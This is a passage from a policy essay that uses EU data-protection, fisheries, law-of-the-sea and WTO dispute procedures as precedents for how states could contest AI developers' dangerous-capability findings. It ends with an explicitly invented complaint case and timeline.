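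Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), each company that operates across borders has one lead regulator, normally the national authority where it has its main European base. For Meta and many other American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. People in Germany or Poland therefore depend on how strict the Irish authority is, much as affected states depend on findings made in San Francisco.

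Article 60 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gives the other authorities a say before the lead authority decides. The procedure works as follows:

1. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the authorities of the other countries concerned.
2. They have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection." If nobody objects, the draft binds them all.
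3. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
4. If it rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit.

Article 65 of the European Union's regulation gives the Board one month to rule by a two-thirds majority, and a second month if the case is complex. If the Board still has no decision, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie. The lead authority may not decide while the Board is deliberating, and then has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

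A single objector can start this process, and because the required majority falls, even a divided Board has to produce an answer. An affected state with the same right could have its complaint examined without first winning a vote of other governments.

### The WhatsApp and Meta cases

The Irish authority opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether Meta's WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. It circulated a draft decision on December 24, 2020, with a proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected. The Irish authority suggested compromises, but none satisfied every objector, so it referred the dispute to the Board on June 3, 2021. The Board ruled on July 28 and told the Irish authority to reassess and increase the fine, which became €225 million, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*.

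Another part of the ruling is closer to a disputed AI finding than the larger fine is. An Irish investigator had proposed that WhatsApp broke a rule on explaining its "legitimate interests" in using people's data. The official who wrote the draft decision disagreed and found no breach. Other authorities objected, and the Board found a breach. The affected countries' regulators had therefore overturned a finding in a company's favor before it took effect.

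The European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021) also shows how the Board filters objections. Germany argued that the proposed fine was too small to deter anyone, since Facebook could absorb several like it, and that other companies would conclude they could ignore the law. The Board admitted that objection. Poland also said the fine was too low but did not explain what risk the draft posed to people's rights, so the Board refused to consider its objection, even though it later required a higher fine. An AI reviewer could likewise require a state to explain what could go wrong if the draft finding stood.

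The next big case concerned Meta's transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States. In a draft decision of July 2022, Ireland's Data Protection Commission proposed that Meta suspend the transfers but pay no fine. Only four of the 47 other authorities objected. All four wanted a fine, and two also wanted Meta to deal with data it had already transferred. The Board ruled on April 13, 2023, and the Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion in its final decision of May 12, according to the Commission's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US*.

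Meta kept transferring data throughout. The draft decision would not stop the transfers immediately, according to *One Month for European DPAs to decide Facebook's EU-US Data Transfers* (2022), a post by the European privacy group noyb. The final decision gave Meta five months to suspend the transfers, and Ireland's High Court then granted the company a short stay, according to Echo Live's *Meta gets short stay over DPC data transfer to US decision*. In July 2023, before the five months were up, the European Commission approved a new legal basis for sending data to the United States, so Meta never had to stop.

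Under the GDPR, the company carries on while the regulator's decision is on hold, so delay usually helps the company. Under the same procedure, delay would hurt an AI developer that needed a final below-threshold finding before it could release a model. The developer would then want a quick ruling and have good reason to hand over its records, while the complaining state might try to delay the process. Deadlines in an AI procedure would have to bind the complainant and the reviewers as well as the developer.

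### Court challenges and the 2025 reform

The GDPR sets deadlines only for the middle of a case. The cooperation rules now in force set no fixed limit on the lead authority's investigation, and the courts can add years at the end.

One case began in July 2018, when the researcher Michael Veale complained that Facebook would not hand over all the data it held on him. The Irish authority produced a preliminary draft in October 2025, with a fine of €360 million to €430 million. Meta sued, and a court order stopped the authority from sending the draft to its counterparts until Meta lost in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Irish High Court throws out Meta's challenge to €360-430m DPC fine* (2026). The other authorities therefore had no draft to object to for nearly eight years after the complaint.

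WhatsApp's challenge to the 2021 ruling has also been slow. A lower EU court held in 2022 that the company could not sue the Board directly. In February 2026 the higher court disagreed, because the ruling had left the Irish authority no discretion, and sent the case back for a first judgment on its substance (Court of Justice of the European Union, *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, 2026). Other cases had been delayed until this one was decided. In 2025 Ireland's Court of Appeal objected to one such delay, in Meta's challenge to €265 million in fines, and called it "clearly inimical" to an efficient decision (The Irish Times, *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules*, 2025). Meta's appeal against the €1.2 billion fine could proceed only after the February ruling (Newman, *Meta's appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*,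 2026). By then Ireland had collected €17.5 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed on large technology companies since 2020 (Business Recorder, *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine*, 2026).

An AI developer would probably want a right of appeal too, and should have one. But if a court could suspend the review itself, as happened in Veale's case, the developer could outlast any complaint.

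In January 2025 an EU court held that the European Data Protection Board can order a lead authority to investigate a complaint again, according to The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board* (2025). For AI, the equivalent would be an order to run more tests.

EU lawmakers have tried to speed up the early stages. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which applies from April 2, 2027, gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft, extendable once by up to 12 months. Within the first three months, the lead authority must send the other authorities a summary of the main issues so that they can raise disagreements early. After receiving objections, it has three months to revise the draft or refer the dispute.

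The new deadlines are fairly soft, since a step taken late remains valid. But if the lead authority misses the extended deadline, another authority that had warned of an urgent need can take temporary measures in its own country, and the law presumes that the matter is urgent. An affected state could have a similar right to restrict a model at home when a review runs late.

Even the reformed timetable would be slow for AI. If someone objects to a draft, nobody revises it, and every step takes as long as the rules allow, the final decision would come about nine months after the draft. At its recent pace, Anthropic could release three successors to a model in that time.

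### A fast panel for fishing disputes

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) limits how much fish its members can catch on the high seas. Its decisions bind members 90 days after they receive notice. According to SPRFMO's *Article 17*, a member can object within the first 60 days, and members have done so three times: Russia in 2013 and 2023, and Ecuador in 2018.

A member can object only on the grounds that the decision discriminates unjustifiably against it or is inconsistent with the organization's founding treaty or the related law of the sea. The objector must also adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect. The decision does not bind the objector in the meantime. A panel of three forms within 30 days after the objection period ends and has 45 days to report.

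In early 2013 the organization set its first binding catch limit for jack mackerel and, after a dispute over Russia's catch records, gave Russia no share. Russia objected on April 19. The panel's report, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel Findings and Recommendations* (2013), came out 77 days later, on July 5. The panel agreed that giving Russia no share was unjustifiable discrimination. But it rejected the quota Russia had given itself, which could have pushed the total catch over the limit. It recommended that Russian ships fish only as long as the total catch stayed under the limit.

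Ecuador's case took 69 days, from March 28 to June 5, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel Findings and Recommendations* (2018). In Russia's second case, the European Union (2023) filed its written arguments on June 14, the panel held a hearing on June 26, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) followed on July 1.

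These panels are quick because the questions are narrow, the dates are fixed, and nobody has to do new science. A complaint that Anthropic reworded CB-2 shortly before applying it would fit a 45-day timetable. A complaint that the published results cannot support the conclusion would also fit, if the developer handed over its records at the start. New virology tests would probably take longer.

The duty to propose an alternative would also be worth copying. A state that objected to a finding would have to say what would satisfy it, such as stronger filters on biology questions or a delay in publishing the weights. Reviewers could then choose a middle option, as the 2013 panel did, instead of having to pick either a full release or a ban. The exemption for the objector would be much less useful, because Norway could refuse to use Mythos 5.2 and still be hit by an epidemic that someone elsewhere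 used the model to cause.

### Temporary orders in the law of the sea

Courts can also deal with slow cases by issuing a temporary order before the final judgment. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state that takes another to arbitration can ask a standing court, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, for an order until the arbitrators take over. The judges must think it plausible that the arbitrators have jurisdiction, and the matter must be too urgent to wait for them. The order can protect either state's rights or prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

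In November 2001 Ireland asked the Tribunal to stop Britain from starting up a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make mixed oxide (MOX) nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Ireland argued that discharges would be irreversible once plutonium entered the plant, and that Britain should have to show that no harm would follow. Britain replied that the risk was tiny and that Ireland had no evidence of serious harm.

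The judges ruled on December 3, after 24 days. They did not think the situation was urgent enough to stop the plant in the short time before the arbitrators took over, partly because Britain had promised that the plant would cause no extra shipments of radioactive material for some months. They ordered the two governments to exchange information, monitor the risks and work out ways to prevent pollution. The plant started up later that month. The arbitrators suspended the case in 2003 because it may have belonged in the EU's courts. Ireland eventually withdrew it, so the arbitrators never decided whether the plant was dangerous.

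Malaysia got more from the same court two years later. Singapore was extending its coastline into the Straits of Johor, and Malaysia said the work was damaging the seabed, coast and fisheries on its side. On October 8, 2003, 33 days after Malaysia applied to the court, the judges declined to stop the work. But they said that harm to the marine environment "cannot be excluded" and ordered the two countries to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects within a year. Until then, Singapore could continue, but not in ways that might irreparably harm Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment. Singapore had also promised to take no irreversible steps on one disputed section during the study.

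The experts finished in November 2004, about a month late. The two governments settled the following April. Singapore reshaped part of the new shoreline and compensated Malaysian fishermen.

A state that sought a similar order against a hosted AI model would face the same difficulty as Ireland, because it would have to show that serious harm was likely within a few weeks. It would have a better argument against publishing the weights, because publication can't be undone, even if the harm comes years later. For the rest of a release, reviewers could follow the Singapore order by letting it continue while experts examined the evidence, and forbidding only irreversible steps. They should list those steps, though, because the 2003 order left Singapore to judge for itself which work might cause irreparable harm.

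### Time allowed and time taken

| Procedure | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea: temporary order | No fixed limit | 24 days (MOX plant); 33 days (land reclamation) |
| South Pacific fisheries: review panel | 75 days from the end of the objection period | 77 days from the objection (Russia, 2013); 69 days (Ecuador, 2018) |
| EU data protection: Board's ruling | Two and a half months once the file is complete | 44 days (WhatsApp) |
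| EU data protection: start of inquiry to final decision | No fixed limit under the rules then in force | Nearly three years (WhatsApp; Meta's data transfers) |
| Malaysia and Singapore: joint expert study | 12 months | 13 months |
| Espoo Convention: inquiry commission | About 10 months | Nearly 23 months (Bystroe) |
| World Bank: deciding whether to investigate | 42 business days, plus the Board's time | More than eight months (Rogun) |
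| WTO: panel and appeal | 12 months as a general rule | About 34 months (New Zealand apples) |
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | About eight days after inspectors arrive | Never used |
| Nuclear test ban: on-site inspection | Up to 130 days | Never used; treaty not in force |

In the procedures that took less than three months, the reviewers decided a narrow question and had most of the material at the start. Several of the slow ones stalled at a step that had no firm deadline, such as Ukraine's payment for the Bystroe inquiry or the Irish investigations. The Malaysian and Singaporean experts nearly kept to their deadline, but gathering and assessing new evidence still took them more than a year. If an AI review has to finish before the next model comes out, reviewers can probably assess the developer's evidence, but they will seldom be able to replace it with new evidence.

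### Should release wait?

If release is not held during the review, as is the case today, a complaint has no effect until reviewers uphold it, so developers and users lose nothing to mistaken complaints. This may be acceptable for a hosted model with working safeguards if the review takes weeks rather than years. But if a model's weights are published, they cannot be recalled, which makes the review of that model almost pointless.

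An automatic hold, which stops a release as soon as a state complains, protects affected states best but is the easiest to abuse. Any government could delay an American model by filing a few pages just before launch. Several states could also extend the hold by complaining one after another. The GDPR avoids that by giving every authority the same four weeks to object, and an AI procedure would need a single window too.

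Reviewers could instead order a hold case by case, as the Hamburg judges can. They would need to find the complaint plausible and decide whether waiting for the full review would allow irreversible harm. The two law of the sea orders took 24 and 33 days, so this is feasible, but only if the developer gives notice about a month before release. Otherwise, the weights could be public before the reviewers meet.

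Under a staged release, the developer would widen access step by step, and a complaint would freeze the release at its current stage. Anthropic already works somewhat like this, with Mythos for vetted users and Fable for everyone else. If Norway complained, Anthropic could keep serving its existing users but could not remove Fable's safeguards or extend Mythos to new groups. This would burden the developer less than a full hold, but it would also protect people less, because vetted users could still misuse the model and thieves could still steal it.

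Some simple arithmetic shows why hosted models and published weights call for different rules. Let *c* be the cost to developers and users of each week of delay, and *q* the chance that the complaint is right. For a hosted model, let *h* be the expected harm from each week that a wrongly released model is available. Each extra week of waiting then adds one week's cost and one week's protection, so a hold is worthwhile if

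*q* × *h* > *c*

The length of the review makes no difference. If *c* is 1 and *q* is 5%, the hold is worthwhile when *h* exceeds 20.

For weights, let *H* be the total expected harm from publishing them wrongly, *r* the chance that reviewers catch the mistake, and *T* the length of the review in weeks. The hold helps only if the reviewers catch the mistake, since the developer will otherwise publish anyway, just later. (This leaves out the small benefit of a later start.) The condition is therefore

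*q* × *r* × *H* > *c* × *T*

If reviewers catch half of all mistakes, *H* has to exceed 400 for a ten-week review and 1,600 for a forty-week one. A faster review makes it easier to justify holding back weights, as long as the reviewers don't become much worse at finding mistakes.

Nobody can precisely measure *H* for a model like Mythos 5.2, and *c* is not trivial. A model that could help an attacker design a pathogen may also help a laboratory design a vaccine, and a developer delayed by a few months could lose its lead to a competitor that faces no complaint. But delaying a model is less disruptive than withdrawing one that people already use. When the US government suspended Fable 5, users lost a tool they had built their work around, whereas a hospital told in advance that a model will be a month late can plan for it.

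The best arrangement would probably treat published weights and hosted access differently. Developers would give notice of a draft finding about a month before release, and an admissible complaint in that month would automatically stop the publication of weights. Hosted access could begin or continue at a limited stage unless the reviewers ordered otherwise. Companies that sell only hosted models would lose little, so they might accept this readily. Companies that publish their weights would object, with some reason, that the rule falls mostly on them, even though many researchers and poorer countries depend on open models.

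None of this would do much about the threshold for AI-accelerated research, because that danger comes largely from how a company uses a model internally. A state contesting a finding on that threshold would have to ask for limits on internal use, which are harder to check and which a developer would resist much more strongly.

The rules would also have to settle whether the hold continues when reviewers miss their deadline. A state that wanted to hurt a developer would benefit from every delay if it did, but ending the hold would reward the developer for being slow with its records. The 2025 GDPR reform pauses the Board's deadline while the Board checks the objections and waits for the company's comments. An AI hold could similarly end on a fixed date, extended by one day for each day the developer was late in producing evidence.

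## What follows when a complaint succeeds

If reviewers upheld Norway's complaint about Mythos 5.2, somebody would still have to act on the ruling. Norway could do a little on its own, but making the model safer would depend on Anthropic, or on the US government forcing Anthropic to act, and both might refuse.

### Six possible outcomes

| Outcome | Who has to act | If the host state refuses to help |
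|---|---|---|
| Published disagreement | The reviewers | They can publish anyway, but without any evidence the host state has kept secret |
| Order to retest | The developer, or a laboratory with access to the model | There is no new test, and reviewers can only call the finding unverified |
| Conditions on release, such as stronger filters | The developer | The developer may accept them voluntarily, and other states can require them in their own markets |
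| Withdrawal of the model | The developer, or the host state by order | The model stays available wherever no government bans it |
| Refusal of market access | The complaining states | They can go ahead, but the host state may retaliate |
| Compensation | The developer or the host state | The complainant gets nothing unless a court or a contract can reach the company's money |

The only remedies that reviewers and complaining states fully control are publishing their disagreement and refusing market access, and these do the least about a pathogen made in another country. An order to retest is probably the easiest of the other remedies to obtain, because the developer would face some delay and embarrassment but wouldn't have to concede that the model is dangerous.

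Compensation is a poor remedy because a state would usually complain before any harm had occurred. The developer could instead pay for precautions in the complaining state, such as disease surveillance or the screening of DNA orders. To claim compensation after an epidemic, the state would have to prove that the model had contributed to it. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have so far only recognized a need for clear legal responsibility.

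### How the WTO makes a losing government comply

Most international courts leave compliance to politicians. Trade panels stay involved after the ruling, as Vidigal (2022), in *Remedies and Compliance*, explains. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding sets out these steps:

1. WTO members adopt the panel's report within 60 days, unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.
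2. The loser has 30 days to tell the other members what it intends to do. If it can't comply immediately, it gets a "reasonable period of time." The two governments can agree on the length, or an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as the guideline maximum.
3. If the governments disagree about whether the loser has complied, a panel (the original one if possible) has 90 days to decide.
4. A loser that has not complied must negotiate compensation if the winner asks, but it doesn't have to agree to any.
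5. If they have no deal 20 days after the period ends, the winner can ask to retaliate by suspending some of its own trade commitments to the loser. The other members must allow it unless they all agree to refuse. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators decide.
6. The winner can keep retaliating until the loser complies or the two settle.

The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm the violation causes. The winner should first try to retaliate in the same sector as the violation, which in most disputes means raising tariffs on goods. It may retaliate in another area, such as intellectual property, if tariffs would be impracticable or ineffective and the circumstances are serious enough.

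The procedure gives the winner no remedy for past harm, so the loser can use the whole of its reasonable period for compliance without penalty. The 15 months to comply and 90 days for a compliance panel could together take about 18 months. An AI procedure would have to complete both steps within weeks.

The rule about equivalent harm would also produce odd results for AI, because any formula that counts losses in money will give the poorest states the smallest right to retaliate, even if more of their people would die. As an invented example, suppose a mistaken finding adds a 0.1% chance each year of an epidemic that would cost Norway $50 billion and Malawi $2 billion. Norway's expected loss would be $50 million a year and Malawi's $2 million.

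### European beef after the ruling

Europe missed the May 13, 1999, deadline to bring its ban on hormone-treated beef into line with the WTO's ruling. According to *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, a page by the US Trade Representative's office, arbitrators put the annual harm to American exports at $116.8 million. On July 26 the United States got permission to retaliate, and it imposed 100% duties on European products worth that much a year. Canada got permission for C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*.

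Europe kept the ban despite the American duties, and both were still in place when the second round of litigation ended in 2008.

The two sides settled in May 2009. Europe agreed to admit a quota of beef from untreated cattle duty-free, and the United States first reduced its extra duties and later suspended them. The quota grew to 45,000 metric tons, but American ranchers complained that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina were filling it. In December 2016 the US government took steps to reinstate the duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. A new agreement in 2019 reserved part of the quota for the United States, a share that would rise to 35,000 tons over seven years. American officials expected annual US duty-free beef exports to Europe to grow from $150 million to $420 million, according to FreightWaves' *Deal to allow more US beef exports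 to EU*.

The United States took twenty years to negotiate access for beef worth more than three times what the arbitrators estimated it was losing. The ban was still in force in August 2025, when the European Commission called its food safety rules a "clear red line" in trade talks, according to Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025).

This kind of compensation is a decent result in a dispute about money, because a rancher who can't sell one kind of beef can sell another. It would be a poor result for Norway, because if the United States offered better terms for Norwegian salmon but left the finding on Mythos 5.2 in place, Norwegians would be richer but still just as exposed to an epidemic.

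### Antigua's victory over the United States

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, complained to the WTO in 2003 that American law was shutting out its online gambling companies. It won in 2005, but in 2007 a compliance panel found that the United States had still not complied.

Antigua then had to find a way to retaliate. It argued that ordinary sanctions would barely affect the United States but would greatly harm Antigua's own economy, according to *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, from the American Society of International Law. Antigua asked instead to suspend protection for American intellectual property, such as films and software, worth $3.4 billion a year. The United States thought the calculation should start from Antigua's total exports of "other commercial services," which were $47 million in 2001 according to official statistics. The arbitrators settled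 on $21 million a year.

WTO members authorized Antigua to retaliate in January 2013, according to Infojustice, an intellectual property blog. Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark but no bite* (2014) reported that Antigua had still not done so by June 2014. In January 2025 its government said a settlement might take "another generation" (Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025)). The American government's page on the case, USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists it as pending.

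Antigua probably held back because it depends on American tourists and goodwill, and because few buyers abroad could legally import unlicensed copies. Malawi would have even less leverage over an AI developer. It could stop protecting Anthropic's copyrights, but nobody in Malawi could copy a model that exists only on Anthropic's servers.

In 2007, the United States announced that it would withdraw gambling from its commitments on trade in services, and it negotiated compensation with larger partners, including the European Union, Japan and Canada. If a developer similarly tries to change its threshold after losing a complaint, an AI agreement should require it to apply the old wording to the disputed model.

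### Appeals to a body with no members

Antigua at least got a final ruling. Since December 2019, a government that loses before a WTO panel has been able to prevent one.

The WTO's Appellate Body needs at least three of its seven seats filled to hear a case. WTO members fill vacancies by consensus, and the United States has blocked every appointment for years, so the number of filled seats fell below three. WTO members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so the losing party can block adoption by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Lawyers call this appealing "into the void." Without an adopted report, the loser has no deadline to comply and the winner has no right to retaliate.

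The Washington International Trade Association (WITA, 2026) counted 59 disputes since late 2020 and 31 appeals to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which cannot hear them because it has no members. Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States made such an appeal at a meeting in February 2026, against a ruling that went against its clean energy tax credits. At the same meeting, it blocked new appointments to the body for the 95th time.

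On November 24, 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the Appellate Body's vacancies be filled, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused, saying it had identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body inventing rights and obligations that governments never agreed to. Members had missed their own 2024 deadline for repairing the system, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found no reported movement between then and September 2026. Since then, members have held information sessions, including one in October on making panel reports final.

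A group of governments set up a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its participants promise to send any appeal between them to arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, and to accept the result. Cambodia joined in September 2026, and the MPIA now covers 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Other governments make similar arrangements for a single case. In June 2026 Indonesia and the EU agreed on the order of the remaining steps in one of their disputes, with the option of appeal arbitration, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026).

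The MPIA restores a binding appeal, but only among governments that choose to join. The participants listed in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) included China, Norway, New Zealand and Barbados, but not the United States or India. Lester, in *Would the United States Join the MPIA?*, thinks WTO dispute settlement is less effective without the United States. The gap would be much worse for AI, because a voluntary arrangement without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers.

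An AI agreement could avoid this fairly easily on paper. An outside official could fill vacancies if member states did not, as UNECE's executive secretary does for Espoo inquiries, and a ruling could become final if nobody heard an appeal within a month or so. But the American complaint has some merit, since governments need a way to correct reviewers who exceed their powers. The agreement could let a large majority of member states overrule an interpretation for future cases while leaving the current ruling in place.

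### Whether a ruling without force matters

Optimism about compliance usually rests on the WTO's record. The foreword to *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025) states that the vast majority of panel and Appellate Body reports lead to compliance. According to Vidigal, governments seldom retaliate even when they have permission, and retaliation serves mainly as a threat that gets the losing government to settle.

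This is weaker evidence than it looks, because losers complied while the threat was there and the record doesn't show what they would have done without it. Many of the cases also concerned a tariff or customs rule that a government could change with little political difficulty at home. The legal scholar Cherie Taylor found that some losing governments had exploited gaps in the rules to avoid complying for long periods, sometimes permanently. In June 2026 the United States was still filing status reports on a copyright dispute with the EU that it lost in 2000.

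Governments still bring WTO complaints even though, since 2019, the losing side has been able to block a ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that no longer functions. They brought 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before (MLex, *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*, 2026). In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs, although the United States could block any ruling this way. Brazil presumably thinks that even a blocked ruling would help it in negotiations or at home. Some losers also choose not to block rulings. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, catalogs disputes from 2020 to 2022 in which the parties went to arbitration or gave up an appeal.

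Outside trade, results have been mixed. Ukraine kept dredging after the Bystroe opinion but eventually passed an environmental assessment law. Anthropic declared its research threshold met five days after METR published, though it may have been about to do so anyway.

Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if treaty members cannot physically stop each other's AI development, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that they would care more about reputation if they still gained from trade with countries that lack advanced AI. If AI made such trade less valuable, affected states could lose influence just as the models became more dangerous.

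A developer may be more sensitive to an adverse ruling than a government, because it has customers, employees and investors who can leave. A company preparing to sell shares would probably have to tell investors about such a ruling if it came from an official body. The ruling could also give the European Commission a reason to open a case that it would not have opened after a letter from a state such as Malawi. Regulators could do little with a vague statement of concern, so the ruling has to identify the faulty step and what would fix it.

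I expect a non-binding ruling to get a developer to rerun a test or publish a missing result, but seldom to withdraw a profitable model.

### What affected states can threaten or offer

Customers are the most obvious source of leverage. Suppose a developer sells $50 billion worth of services a year, of which Norway buys 0.5% and Malawi 0.01%. By threatening to stop buying, Norway puts $250 million of sales at risk and Malawi $5 million. If a new round of tests cost $10 million, Norway's threat might be enough and Malawi's would not. If the ruling required a delay that cost $2 billion, the complaining states would need to account for at least 4% of sales between them. (This counts all sales as profit, so it flatters the complainants. A developer might also refuse a cheap demand to discourage others.)

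The threat also has to be believable. Carrying it out would deprive hospitals and companies in the complaining state of a tool they use, but they could often switch to a rival developer's model. The state can therefore put pressure on one company more easily than on the United States or the whole industry.

Public procurement may be more useful than a ban, because a government can set its terms before it buys. A ministry could require a kill switch like the one Barbados wanted, independent review of the developer's findings, and a fixed payment if the developer withheld records or ignored the result. If the contract sent disputes to arbitration, courts in most countries, including the United States and China, would normally have to enforce the award under the New York Convention of 1958. The complainant would not need a treaty with the host state, because the developer would have consented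 in the contract. The US government could still classify the records or forbid the company to share them, and a developer could refuse to sell to a small ministry on these terms. Refusing would be harder if the African Union or a group of Caribbean states bought together.

Hosting data centers gives a few countries additional leverage. In 2025 OpenAI announced large projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, both of which later supported the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. A country has the most influence before construction, when it can attach conditions to land, power and permits. Afterward, breaking its promises could expose it to claims from investors and deter future projects. Norwegian law also applies to a model running on servers in Norway, so Norway could in principle require access for testing. Developers might respond by keeping their most sensitive models elsewhere.

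Mineral exports give affected states less leverage than their share of production suggests. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and Chile is the largest producer of copper, but these metals pass through refiners and manufacturers in several countries before reaching a data center. An export ban would hurt carmakers and phone companies first, and the exporting country would lose income immediately. It might also break WTO rules. Indonesia lost a case in 2022 over its ban on nickel ore exports, but it blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. The broken appeals system can therefore protect developing countries too.

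The United States is also making its own supply arrangements. It signed a critical minerals partnership with the EU in April 2026, and Finland, Sweden and Greece have aligned themselves with Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, according to *US-EU Trade Deal*, a commentary by the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group. Finland and Norway launched the Call, so Finland would be pressing the United States over AI while relying on it for part of its supply chain.

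Acting together would solve some of these problems. In 2002 African governments proposed that when a developing country won a WTO case, every member should be able to retaliate on its behalf. Mexico proposed letting a winner sell another member its right to retaliate. WTO members adopted neither rule, though either might have made Antigua's victory worth something.

An AI agreement could let every member restrict a model once reviewers had upheld a complaint about it, even if another party had filed the complaint. Members should be allowed but not required to do this, since Pakistan, for example, has reason to fear losing access because of a case it did not bring. But each member would then be tempted to keep using the model and leave the boycott to others. Too much pressure could also drive a host state out of the agreement.

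Members could reduce the temptation by agreeing on a modest consequence in advance. For example, if reviewers rejected a finding that a model was below the threshold, public bodies would sign no new contracts for it until the developer retested it or added the missing safeguards. Existing users would keep their access, and the developer could afford the steps needed to end the restriction.

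## A complaint worked through from filing to outcome

In this invented case, a group of governments, including the United States, has agreed to a complaint procedure assembled from the precedents. An American developer called Larkfield finds that its new model, Kestrel 3, falls below a biology threshold worded like Anthropic's CB-2. New Zealand disputes the finding, and Malawi and Barbados join the complaint, which runs through the spring of 2028.

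Larkfield's test results copy those Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, so the case gives some idea of what a state could do with a real system card. It does not imply that Anthropic's finding was wrong.

### Larkfield's evidence

Much of the evidence supports Larkfield. Experts planned attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4. The model kept proposing the same design however people prompted it, and it understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Anthropic considered weaknesses like these enough to keep a model below the CB-2 threshold.

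Two other results are more awkward. In a 16-hour exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI expert, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a generalist on three. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organizers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though the specialists were still a little better at spotting technical problems.

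In a test of designing RNA sequences, one of the model's eight attempts beat the best of 57 human participants at predicting how well sequences would work. Each attempt was limited to one million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an attempt costs at most $40, and a well-funded team could spend far more.

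### The calendar

Larkfield plans to release Kestrel on April 5. To be useful, a ruling has to come before Larkfield releases its next model. If that model followed 69 days after Kestrel, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5.1, it would come out on June 13.

The calendar below is ambitious because it allows 74 days from filing to ruling, including a retest. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took 52 days from the first private documents to the finished text, and METR ran no new tests for it.

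| Date and step | Choice made | Precedent | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6: notice | Larkfield sends every member state its draft finding 30 days before release | EU data protection, where regulators object to drafts before decisions take effect | Drafts arrive late or without test results |
| March 8: request for the file | Larkfield must give its reasons within a week, before New Zealand has to prove anything | The SPS Agreement's right to demand reasons | The answer repeats the public summary |
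| March 20: filing | One state can file alone, and others can join | The World Bank's Rogun case, where a rule about territory shut out people downstream | Scientists criticize findings, but no state ever files |
| March 27: admission | A standing panel decides, and only three-quarters of the other member states can stop it | Chemical weapons inspections, which abstentions cannot block | Votes follow alliances, whatever the evidence |
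| March 31: reviewers | The panel appoints three specialists who had no part in the tests or the threshold | The second hormones case, where two experts had to assess criticism of their own work | Every willing candidate depends on the developer |
| April 3: access | Reviewers read the records in Larkfield's offices | Managed access under the chemical weapons treaty | Reviewers get summaries instead of transcripts |
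| April 24 to May 12: retest | Reviewers test the model, and a common fund pays | The Bystroe inquiry, where experts corrected a mistaken finding but a late payment delayed them | The money or the right version of the model arrives late |
| May 19: draft ruling | Both sides have a week to correct facts | METR, which published its review before and after corrections | The conclusion softens without new evidence |
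| June 2: ruling | Reviewers decide whether the evidence rules out that Kestrel has reached the threshold | WTO food cases, which check reasoning more strictly than science | The ruling identifies no faulty step |
| June 16 and September 1: follow-up | Larkfield states its plans, and the same reviewers later check them | WTO compliance panels | Larkfield monitors its own progress, as World Bank management does |

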